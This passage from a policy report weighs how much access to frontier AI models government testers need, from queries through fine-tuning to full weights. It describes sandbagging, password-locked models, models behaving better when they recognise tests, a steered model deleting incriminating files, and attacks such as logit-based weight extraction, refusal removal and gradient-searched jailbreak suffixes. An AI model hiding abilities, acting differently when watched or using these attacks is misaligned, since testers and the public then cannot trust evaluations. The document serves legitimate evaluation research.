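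Even when a model really can't complete a task, it can be hard to tell which ability it lacks. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of The Last Ones, and AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

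**Sandbagging** is the hardest to rule out with queries, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an unintended one. A tester might suspect it if a model solves hard problems and fails easier ones of the same kind, but a model that underperformed consistently would not show this pattern. METR's warning about its o3 tests applies to most query tests.

### How many queries are enough?

If a model misbehaves with probability p on each query, and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n queries is (1 − p)^n. A tester who sees no misbehaviour in 300 queries can find the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence by solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of queries gives about the same result.

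A 1% failure rate is high for a popular product. If customers send a million similar requests a day, a model with a perfect score in the test could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 queries, a tester who sends 300 queries has about a 3% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^300). For a 95% chance, the tester needs 29,956 queries (ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999)).

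| Independent queries | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

The first row matters for long tasks, which testers can rarely afford to repeat many times. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is 1 in 10, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time, and the agencies would have reported that the model couldn't complete the attack. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $25,000, and 30,000 runs would cost about $2.5 million.

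The arithmetic also holds only if the queries are independent and resemble the use the tester cares about. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 separate trials. Testers can't sample all possible inputs, so they must guess which ones matter, and Casper and colleagues warn that these choices bias the results. If a behaviour appears only after a secret trigger phrase, testers who never include the phrase won't find it, whether they run 300 queries or 30,000.

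The same arithmetic favors attackers, who can keep trying. If a safeguard fails on 1% of independent attempts, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

### Getting more out of queries

The most useful addition is probably the model's raw chain of thought. Besides separating refusals from inability, it can reveal dangerous reasoning, as Charnock and colleagues note. If a model writes that it will answer wrongly on purpose, the tester has strong evidence of sandbagging. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, since the written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer.

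A demand should therefore specify the raw text of the model's reasoning, because a summary could omit a crucial sentence. Governments should also ask what the developer has done to keep the reasoning faithful, which Charnock and colleagues list as something a developer can disclose. They should also ask whether training penalised particular thoughts, since that could teach a model to stop writing those thoughts down without changing what it does.

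Testers can compare the finished model with earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training). If an earlier checkpoint could do a task that the finished model fails, inability becomes a less likely explanation, though later training can weaken a skill by accident. Testers also need continued access to one fixed version, or they can't repeat a surprising result after the developer updates the model.

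Higher rate limits and more time allow a larger sample. Running 30,000 queries in 20 business days requires 1,500 a day, so an agency should calculate how many it needs before it agrees to a limit. Long tasks also need a sufficient token allowance, because attempts that stop early are of little use. Switching off the filters or testing a version without refusal training addresses refusals more directly than these measures do, and the agency still needs only query access.

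### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently during the test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed low rates of deception, but this may have been partly because it recognised the tests.

To test how much an AI agent could learn about its surroundings, AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely). According to a summary on AISI's blog, the agent identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

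This is good evidence that agents can work out where they are, but it doesn't show how much their behaviour changes as a result. A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also attack a simulated network more readily because the network is obviously an exercise, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

If a model recognises every test, even 30,000 clean results show only how it behaves in tests. Testers can make tasks more realistic, remove names and other clues that reveal a test, and compare results with and without those clues. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

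Whether a model knows it is being tested matters much less when it succeeds at something difficult, such as breaking into a network, because the success still shows that it has the ability.

### What each side gives away

The developer exposes little more than the model's behaviour, so it would find it hard to call query access disproportionate.

The agency may reveal more than the developer does, because its questions pass through the developer's systems. Keeping those questions secret is valuable because developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is an example. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The gap to Opus 4.8 was smaller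 on a well-known public test, 75.3% to 87.1%, though the two tests measure different skills.

CAISI kept its questions from Z.ai by running the published weights on its own servers. With a closed model, the agency can ask the developer not to log prompts and outputs, and the EU's implementing regulation lets the Commission require this. The agency can also hold some questions back until the last days of testing to give the developer less time to react. Or it can use ordinary accounts, as GAO did, so the developer doesn't know which questions came from the government. But ordinary accounts have filters and usage limits, and the developer may suspend them, so they are better for testing the product than for finding the most the model can do.

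## What partial internals and fine-tuning add

Testers who can only query a model struggle to measure rare behaviour and to explain low scores. Token probabilities help with rare behaviour, because a tester can calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. Fine-tuning helps with low scores, because a little training can bring out abilities that testers haven't found by prompting. The developer can provide both without handing over the weights.

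### Calculating the chance of an answer

The probability that a model gives an exact answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a model is to give a particular dangerous answer five tokens long. The tester submits the question and answer together, and the system returns probabilities of 10%, 5%, 20%, 2% and 5% for the five tokens, which multiply to one in a million. A tester who could only query the model would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once.

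Token probabilities also make ordinary scores more precise. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing correctly on each of 100 multiple-choice questions, sampling one answer per question gives a score with a standard error of about 5 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100)). Reading the probabilities gives the 60% directly, though the score still depends on which questions the tester chose.

The method works best for short, fixed answers. A model can express the same dangerous idea in many ways, so the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability that the model expresses the idea. If the model reasons before answering, the probability of the answer depends on what it wrote while reasoning, so the tester has to sample many chains of thought and average over them.

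The calculation is nearly useless for long agent tasks. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens while breaking into a network, with a typical probability of 90% per token. The chance of that exact transcript is about 1 in 10^458, yet the agent might succeed half the time by other routes. The tester needs the combined probability of every successful transcript, but there are too many to list, so the tester has to run the task repeatedly and count the successes, as with plain queries. Probabilities can still help with a single decision, such as whether the agent runs a forbidden command at a given point.

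Governments should demand the probability that the model assigns to text the tester supplies, because an interface that shows only the few most likely next tokens will often leave out the ones that matter to the test. OpenAI's public API used to return these probabilities for text supplied by the user, but the company removed that option in 2023.

### What token probabilities reveal about the model

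Developers have a reason to be careful with these numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out the width of five OpenAI models through the public API, with the company's permission. A model's width is how many numbers its last layer receives, usually a few thousand. The layer turns them into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 for GPT-4, so every list of logits is a mixture of the same few thousand ingredients. Someone who collects enough lists can count the ingredients, which gives the width, and can then recover the layer's weights in a scrambled but mathematically equivalent form.

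| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Where the table gives an estimate, the researchers chose not to extract the weights. One layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the others. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

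The attack also used "logit bias", a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely. The attack cost about ten times as much when logit bias and probabilities couldn't be used together, but slower versions worked with logit bias alone. A developer therefore gains little protection by refusing probabilities to a government tester if it offers customers unrestricted logit bias.

The test also needs far fewer values than the attack. To find a width of 2,048, an attacker needs scores for more than 2,048 tokens on each of more than 2,048 prompts, or about 4.2 million values. A test that scores 1,000 answers of 20 tokens each needs 20,000 values. A limit between these two figures would allow the test and stop this attack, which addresses the developer's concern better than withholding the probabilities.

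### Fine-tuning as a test

For a fine-tuning test, the tester collects examples of a task, each with a prompt and a good answer. The developer's system trains a copy of the model to make those answers more likely. The tester then compares the copy with the original on questions not in the training examples. If good answers are hard to write but easy to recognise, the tester can use reinforcement learning instead, in which the system scores the model's attempts and trains it to make the better ones more likely.

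Prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better prompt might always raise the score. Fine-tuning changes the model to improve its score, so it usually gets closer to the most the model can do. Charnock and colleagues describe the result as a more reliable upper bound, although better examples or longer training could still raise the score.

They also specify that the fine-tuning should be "unfiltered". A service that screens out dangerous training data would reject the examples a biosecurity tester needs.

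### Recovering abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers know of few natural cases in which a model hides an ability, so they create artificial ones. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They tried several methods of recovering the full performance without the password. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that performance each method recovered.

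On tasks with long written answers, such as coding and maths, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities, because Anthropic trained the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but did worse at maths, because the locked model produced few correct attempts to reward.

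A password lock is probably easier to remove than whatever might hide a real model's abilities. In a toy task, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked after training.

The UK's AISI and others later tried the same kind of lock on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task brought out the full ability of both locked models. Training on other tasks was less reliable and failed on a model that underperformed only on a hacking test. An agency that wants to rule out a hidden ability may therefore need good examples of the dangerous task itself.

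Reinforcement learning could also fail if a model recognises the training and avoids trying good answers, because the training can only reward answers the model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines this possibility in a simulated biosecurity test.

### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

If a model scores higher after fine-tuning, it may have had the ability already, or the tester may have taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each bring out an existing ability or create a new one, so the type of training doesn't settle the question.

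A tester can separate the two with a control, a similar model believed to lack the ability. The tester trains both models on the same examples for the same number of steps and compares their progress.

| Tested model | Control model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves quickly | Barely improves | The tested model already had the ability |
| Improves | Improves about as much | The training taught the task, or just the answer format |
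| Barely improves | Barely improves | The examples or the training are too weak to tell |
| Barely improves | Improves | The examples work, but the tested model lacks the groundwork or is resisting |

Learning speed is informative because a model needs less training to produce something it has already partly learned. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measured how fast a model learned the identifier codes of medical terms. The strongest predictor of fast learning was knowledge that the model already had but couldn't reliably produce.

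Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, express the idea in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in 32, encoding that answer takes 5 bits, and at 1 in 2 it takes 1 bit. They record the number of bits for each training answer just before the model trains on it, subtract the average number per answer on new questions after training, and add up the differences.

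Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples, and its loss falls from 5 bits per example to 1. If the loss drops right after the first 10 examples, the total loss above that final level is about 40 bits, which suggests that the model already had the ability. If the loss falls steadily over all 1,000, the total is about 2,000 bits, which looks more like the fine-tuning taught the ability. The tester still has to check the final score, because a total near zero can also mean that the model learned nothing. An early drop may also mean only that the model learned the answer format.

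In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, two control models that weren't hiding anything gained 10 percentage points on a test after training on one demonstration. A tester who treated every gain of that size as proof of a hidden ability would have been wrong about both models.

Limiting how much of the model training can change may make the comparison sharper. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) let training change only 3–25% of the adjustable weights. One of the models they tested, the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is known to sometimes claim it has run code when it hasn't. When training could change 5% of those weights, it brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level reached when it could change all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the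 model, the figure was 0%.

When fine-tuning could change all the adjustable weights, the difference between the behaviours disappeared. So a tester who fine-tunes a model without limits or a control can't tell from the result what the model could do beforehand. Kane and colleagues tested behaviours, not skills such as hacking, and haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

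### Predicting the worst case by altering a model

Fine-tuning can also help testers estimate what an undiscovered prompt attack might achieve. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They had trained 64 of the versions to forget hazardous biology, and other researchers had trained the last one to do so. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six ways of altering the model, including fine-tuning.

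The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After the most successful forgetting method, it answered 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best alteration to the model raised it to 66%.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as a secret prompt attack devised by AISI on 60. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts could do, though the estimate could still be too low.

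All 65 versions came from one small model, so the result may not hold for frontier models. The strongest fine-tuning attacks also used biology papers as training data, which may have retaught the model some of the knowledge, and the study had no control model that had never learned it. If customers can only prompt a product, an estimate that includes newly taught knowledge may overstate the danger.

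Altering a model can also damage it, leaving it willing to help with dangerous requests but no longer competent. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing these attacks and defences, therefore measures general ability as well as harmful answers.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published a test of how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had good training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in hacking and biology, using a web browser and specialist data for the biology training.

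Scores rose substantially on many biology tests. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On external tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.

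The hacking training achieved very little. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no version got through the simulated networks without hints. There were no refusals for the training to remove. The model failed mostly because it managed time and tools badly, which more hacking practice didn't fix.

OpenAI released the weights. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields.

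The design is a good template for an agency because it specifies the attacker's budget and includes results for a version with only the refusals removed, which shows what the further training added. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open models it used for comparison, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging its own product. The hacking result is weak evidence about 2026 models, which are much better at long tasks.

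### Hazardous copies and training data

A successful fine-tuning test leaves behind a model that will help with the dangerous task. OpenAI withheld its altered weights and described the training only in general terms. The training examples can be hazardous too, since a good set consists of correct answers to dangerous questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that custom datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards could help attackers if leaked.

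The agency could train the model on harmless tasks that need similar skills, which would make a leak less damaging. But the test could then miss a model that underperforms on only one task, as in Taylor and colleagues' hacking example.

Both the agency and the developer have something to protect. The agency sends its training examples, which might draw on classified knowledge of weapons, to the developer's system. The developer then stores an altered copy of its model whose training the agency controlled. Before training starts, they need to agree on who may query the copy, who may see the examples, and when to delete both.

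### When a demand for fine-tuning is justified

Fine-tuning suits an agency that wants to know what someone else could turn the model into. This matters most when users can fine-tune the model, when the developer plans to release the weights, or when someone might steal them.

In those situations, it doesn't much matter whether the training revealed the ability or taught it, because an attacker could train the model the same way. But the attacker would have to be able to afford it. An agency that spends $5 million on training learns little about what someone with $500 could do. The control becomes essential when testers want to know whether the model is hiding an ability from them.

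A developer that already sells fine-tuning will find it hard to call the same access disproportionate, although it can fairly ask for extra protection when it switches off the screening of training data. The objection is stronger if the developer offers only a chat window, because its customers can't retrain the model. The agency would then have to justify fine-tuning access by citing the risk of theft, a suspected hidden ability, or the use of fine-tuning to predict prompt attacks. It might also need to remove the model's refusals itself if the developer has no version without them.

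The EU's implementing regulation doesn't name fine-tuning in its open-ended list of access types. A decision that requires fine-tuning should name it, because a developer could argue that "access through an API" means only sending prompts.

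## What full access to weights adds, and what a transferred copy adds to that

Fine-tuning lets testers find out how a model could behave after further training. With white-box access, they can also examine what the model computes as it answers, and change parts of that computation to see how the answers change. A copy of the weights adds no further techniques, but it changes who controls the tests and for how long, and it creates a second place from which someone could steal the model.

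### Reading and changing a model's internals

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that detects a concept in a model's activations. To build one for "this is a test", a tester might collect 500 prompts that are plainly tests and 500 ordinary requests, and record the activations at one layer for each prompt. A computer then finds a multiplier for each activation so that the formula best separates the two groups. For a new prompt, the probe multiplies each activation by its multiplier and adds up the results to get a score. With only two activations, 3 and 1, and multipliers of 2 and −1, the score is 5. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection.

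A probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, or a coincidental pattern, such as test prompts being longer. Steering checks whether a concept affects behaviour. The tester finds a direction in the activations that represents the concept, then adds it while the model runs to strengthen the concept, or subtracts it to suppress the concept. If the answers change, and random directions of the same size don't change them, the concept probably influences behaviour.

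Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used steering to explain a low score. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. They then suppressed a single "refusal" feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. (A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to represent one recognisable concept. Researchers find features by training a separate program on those activations.) Someone who saw only the 48.1% could have concluded that the model didn't know the subject. In this preliminary experiment, a tester with only query access could have discovered that it did by deleting the harmful statement, but that wouldn't be possible if the question itself were dangerous.

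Gradients speed up the search for failures. Suppose a tester wants 20 tokens that, added to a prompt, make the model give a forbidden answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 million ways to change one of the 20. A tester who can only query the model would have to try these one at a time, whereas a single gradient calculation estimates the effect of them all. The tester then tries the most promising changes, keeps the best and repeats. The estimates are rough, so a failed search doesn't prove that no such text exists.

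Testers can also look for the features behind bad behaviour. OpenAI compared 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions), each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. It estimated how much each feature contributed to each answer and picked the 100 features whose contributions differed most between the good and bad answers. Many were linked to words such as "fraudulent" and "hacker". OpenAI then measured separately whether these features caused the bad answers.

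Full access also lets testers train with objectives they design themselves. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions mentioned ways to avoid detection. A tester couldn't build this tool through an ordinary fine-tuning interface, which accepts only prompts and good answers. Another method, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, trains a model to report behaviours that it learned during fine-tuning.

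Some of these tests need much less than full access. Tlaie and Farrell classify steering and similar work on individual layers as grey-box methods. An agency that wants to run one probe could ask for the activations of one layer, and would struggle to justify demanding more. But testers seldom know in advance which layer to read, and following a computation from layer to layer requires wider access.

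### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well only because it recognised tests?

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its 2025 report on testing that model, describes a white-box investigation in detail. The researchers used 100 "honeypot" prompts, staged situations in which the model could benefit by doing something wrong. In one, the model worked for a company and could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100 situations, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

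To test whether this recognition explained the good behaviour, Anthropic chose 14 directions that seemed related to the recognition. Ten were features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The researchers made the other four by comparing pairs of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They suppressed each direction in turn and reran the prompts.

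| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, test recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Suppressing ten random features of the same size produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the change. The perfect score therefore seems to have depended partly on the model recognising tests. But the 8–9% comes from the most effective of the 14 directions, at a strength Anthropic chose to produce the largest effect without garbling the output, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Most directions gave 1–5% or nothing.

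Other explanations are possible. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, since in one run the altered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The directions may also have mixed test recognition with ethics, although Anthropic thought this less likely. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Even where recognition does improve behaviour, the model is not necessarily pretending, because noticing a test might prompt it to apply its principles.

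One of Anthropic's checks needed only logits. For each token, the researchers subtracted an older model's logit from Sonnet 4.5's, multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added the result to Sonnet 4.5's logit. If the older model scores a token at 2 and the newer one at 3, a multiplier of 1 gives 4. Exaggerating the difference between the models made remarks about testing more common, and produced one in a scenario where the normal model had made none. An agency could therefore do part of this investigation with grey-box access to two versions of a model.

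Anthropic recommended that white-box audits "become a standard component of pre-release safety evaluations". An agency could cite that recommendation if Anthropic called white-box access excessive.

Test recognition has become more common since then. Anthropic used internal readings to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticised the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic had looked at that effect for Mythos Preview in April. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, suppressing test recognition made that model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception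 and power-seeking.

Testers can sometimes use queries alone to study how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and covers a single task. The method also requires a task that the model doesn't already treat as a test. Otherwise, the extra line will change little, and testers will need access to the activations to suppress the recognition.

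### How reliable is evidence from internals?

Developers' own researchers are cautious about these tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, had stopped trying to explain them completely and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had said a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it too had given up on complete reverse-engineering. One reason for Anthropic's shift is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes reading internals more valuable,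 but the Anthropic team considers its tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

False alarms are one problem with tools that describe a model's activations. Anthropic used its tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the tool flagged the model as recognising a test in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned a test. But it also flagged about 4% of cases from ordinary use, where there was no test, so a rate just above 5% could be mostly false alarms.

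False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rarer. Suppose 1 answer in 100 is deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of deceptive answers but wrongly flags 4% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag 90 deceptive ones and 396 honest ones, so fewer than one in five flagged answers will be deceptive.

A test that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. A probe detects only what it learned from its examples, and researchers have few examples of a frontier model actually hiding something. Descriptions of activations in words can also mislead, because training rewards them for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Gradient-based tools are also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool for reading concepts at a model's intermediate layers, and much of the gain came from discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings.

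An agency has strong grounds to act on a finding from a model's internals when the finding leads to a result it can check in another way. For example, if suppressing refusals gets the model to give correct answers about a pathogen, a biologist can confirm them. The agency would have weak grounds for blocking a model because of one probe score, or for clearing a model because no probe detected anything.

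### What a copy adds to access on the developer's systems

The strongest reason to transfer a copy is to test with classified material. An agency may want to ask questions based on secret knowledge of nuclear weapons, or run the classified hacking benchmarks that Executive Order 14409 calls for. It can't normally send these to a company's ordinary servers. Hosted access could match a copy only if the developer had premises, machines and staff cleared for the material. The developer could also install the model on a classified network and administer it there. The weights would then leave the company's buildings, but the testers wouldn't control the file. Unclassified substitute questions avoid the problem, but they may miss the knowledge that worries the agency most.

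A copy also lets testers work unobserved. When the developer hosts the model, it could learn which concepts testers probe for as well as which questions they ask. It might then train the next version not to set off the probe, without fixing the behaviour. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs of the testers' work, which removes most of this advantage if the developer complies. If the agency thinks the developer would secretly keep records, it needs a copy or hardware that prevents the developer from seeing the testers' work.

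Hosted access can probably protect against model swapping as well as a transferred copy can, because both require somebody to compare the tested model with the one on sale. A developer that hosts the tests could run a tamer model behind the interface, but it could also hand over a tamer model's weights, and the agency would then be examining a file that customers never use. The developer can compute a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and the agency can check that the tested and deployed files have the same one. The agency still needs proof that the machines are really running that file. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on "provable inference", which may eventually help with this.

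Agencies need to be able to repeat a test years later. Charnock and colleagues point out that stable access to one version of a model also makes it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. An agency might also want to re-examine a retired model with better tools after an incident. Requiring the developer to keep the weights and the software that runs them, and to reopen access on request, would serve nearly as well as a copy. This would fail if the company went bankrupt or destroyed the file, so the agency could ask for a deposit with a trusted third party that releases the weights only in those circumstances. The deposit is another copy to protect, but it can stay offline.

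Finally, a copy makes the agency less dependent on the developer. A developer can close a testing account, or assign so few staff to it that the work drags on, but it can't switch off a model on a government computer. AISI's loss of early access to Mythos 5.1 shows why an agency might care. But the agency will still need the developer for the next release. If the law provides serious daily fines for obstruction, hosted access gives the agency nearly the same independence. If the developer is abroad and has nothing the agency can fine, a copy would be more useful, but the agency would also have little power to make the company hand one over.

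### Theft, and why a transfer is permanent

Model weights are easy to move. Developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours.

Model weights are hard to protect. The 38 attacks that BSA cited come from RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, and they range from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws that nobody else has discovered. RAND defined five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. It expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level. It also advised them to keep all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems,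 and transferring a copy to a government adds another system.

The added risk depends on who receives the copy. Suppose the developer has a 2% chance of losing the weights each year. If a government agency with equally good security holds a second copy, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is about 4%, assuming the risks are independent (1 − 0.98²). If a contractor with a 5% risk holds it instead, the chance is about 7%. An intelligence agency's classified network may well be safer than the developer's own systems, but storing a copy there doesn't reduce the developer's 2% risk.

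A thief would also escape most of the protections that developers rely on. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the two models have identical weights. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block requests in dangerous fields. As a precaution, Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It relies on real-time filters, checks on who may bypass them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and rapid responses to new jailbreaks, all of which work only while Anthropic runs the model.

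Transferring a copy carries risks besides theft. Tlaie and Farrell include manipulation among the risks of remote evaluation, and a developer that has handed over a file can't easily tell whether someone altered it before the tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who work with several companies may also carry know-how from one to another, but this can happen under hosted white-box access too, so it is only a weak argument against transferring a copy.

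Unlike hosted access, a transfer is also permanent. With hosted access, the developer can end a tester's session and check what left its systems. If an agency says it has deleted a transferred copy, the developer has only the agency's word that every backup is gone too. A later government could decide to use the model for something other than safety testing, such as hacking, and the developer might not find out. A court that ruled the demand unlawful could order deletion, but it couldn't make anyone forget what they had learned from the file or recover a copy that someone had already stolen.

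If an agency takes a copy, the terms should name the person responsible for it, limit its use to the stated tests and forbid further copies. Charnock and colleagues list suitable controls from other industries: screened staff, accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's job requires, separation of duties, no wireless connections and a record of every operation. The agency should store the weights encrypted, keep the testing machines off the internet and tell the developer at once about any suspected breach. The terms should also set a date for deleting the copy and allow a representative of the developer to witness the deletion.

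## Showing that query access is not enough

Deeper access exposes a developer to greater losses, so an agency that wants more than queries should have to explain why queries won't answer its question. Lawyers call this explanation a showing. It has to concern the particular model in dispute and name a test that works, since even full access can lead to wrong conclusions. In one careful experiment, auditors who had full copies of five models, and could read their internals and retrain them, still misjudged three.

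### The general argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues give general reasons why query access is not enough. Testers can't try every input, so they tend to miss failures that ordinary test questions don't trigger, such as jailbreaks and backdoors. A developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. Explanations of a model's decisions based only on its inputs and outputs are often misleading.

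All of this is persuasive, but it shows only that query tests can miss things. An agency still has to give some reason to think they missed something in the model it is testing. Casper and colleagues' own recommendation of more access is conditional on people wanting more scrutiny. If their paper were enough, an agency could demand white-box access to every model on the market, and the necessity test would not limit such demands.

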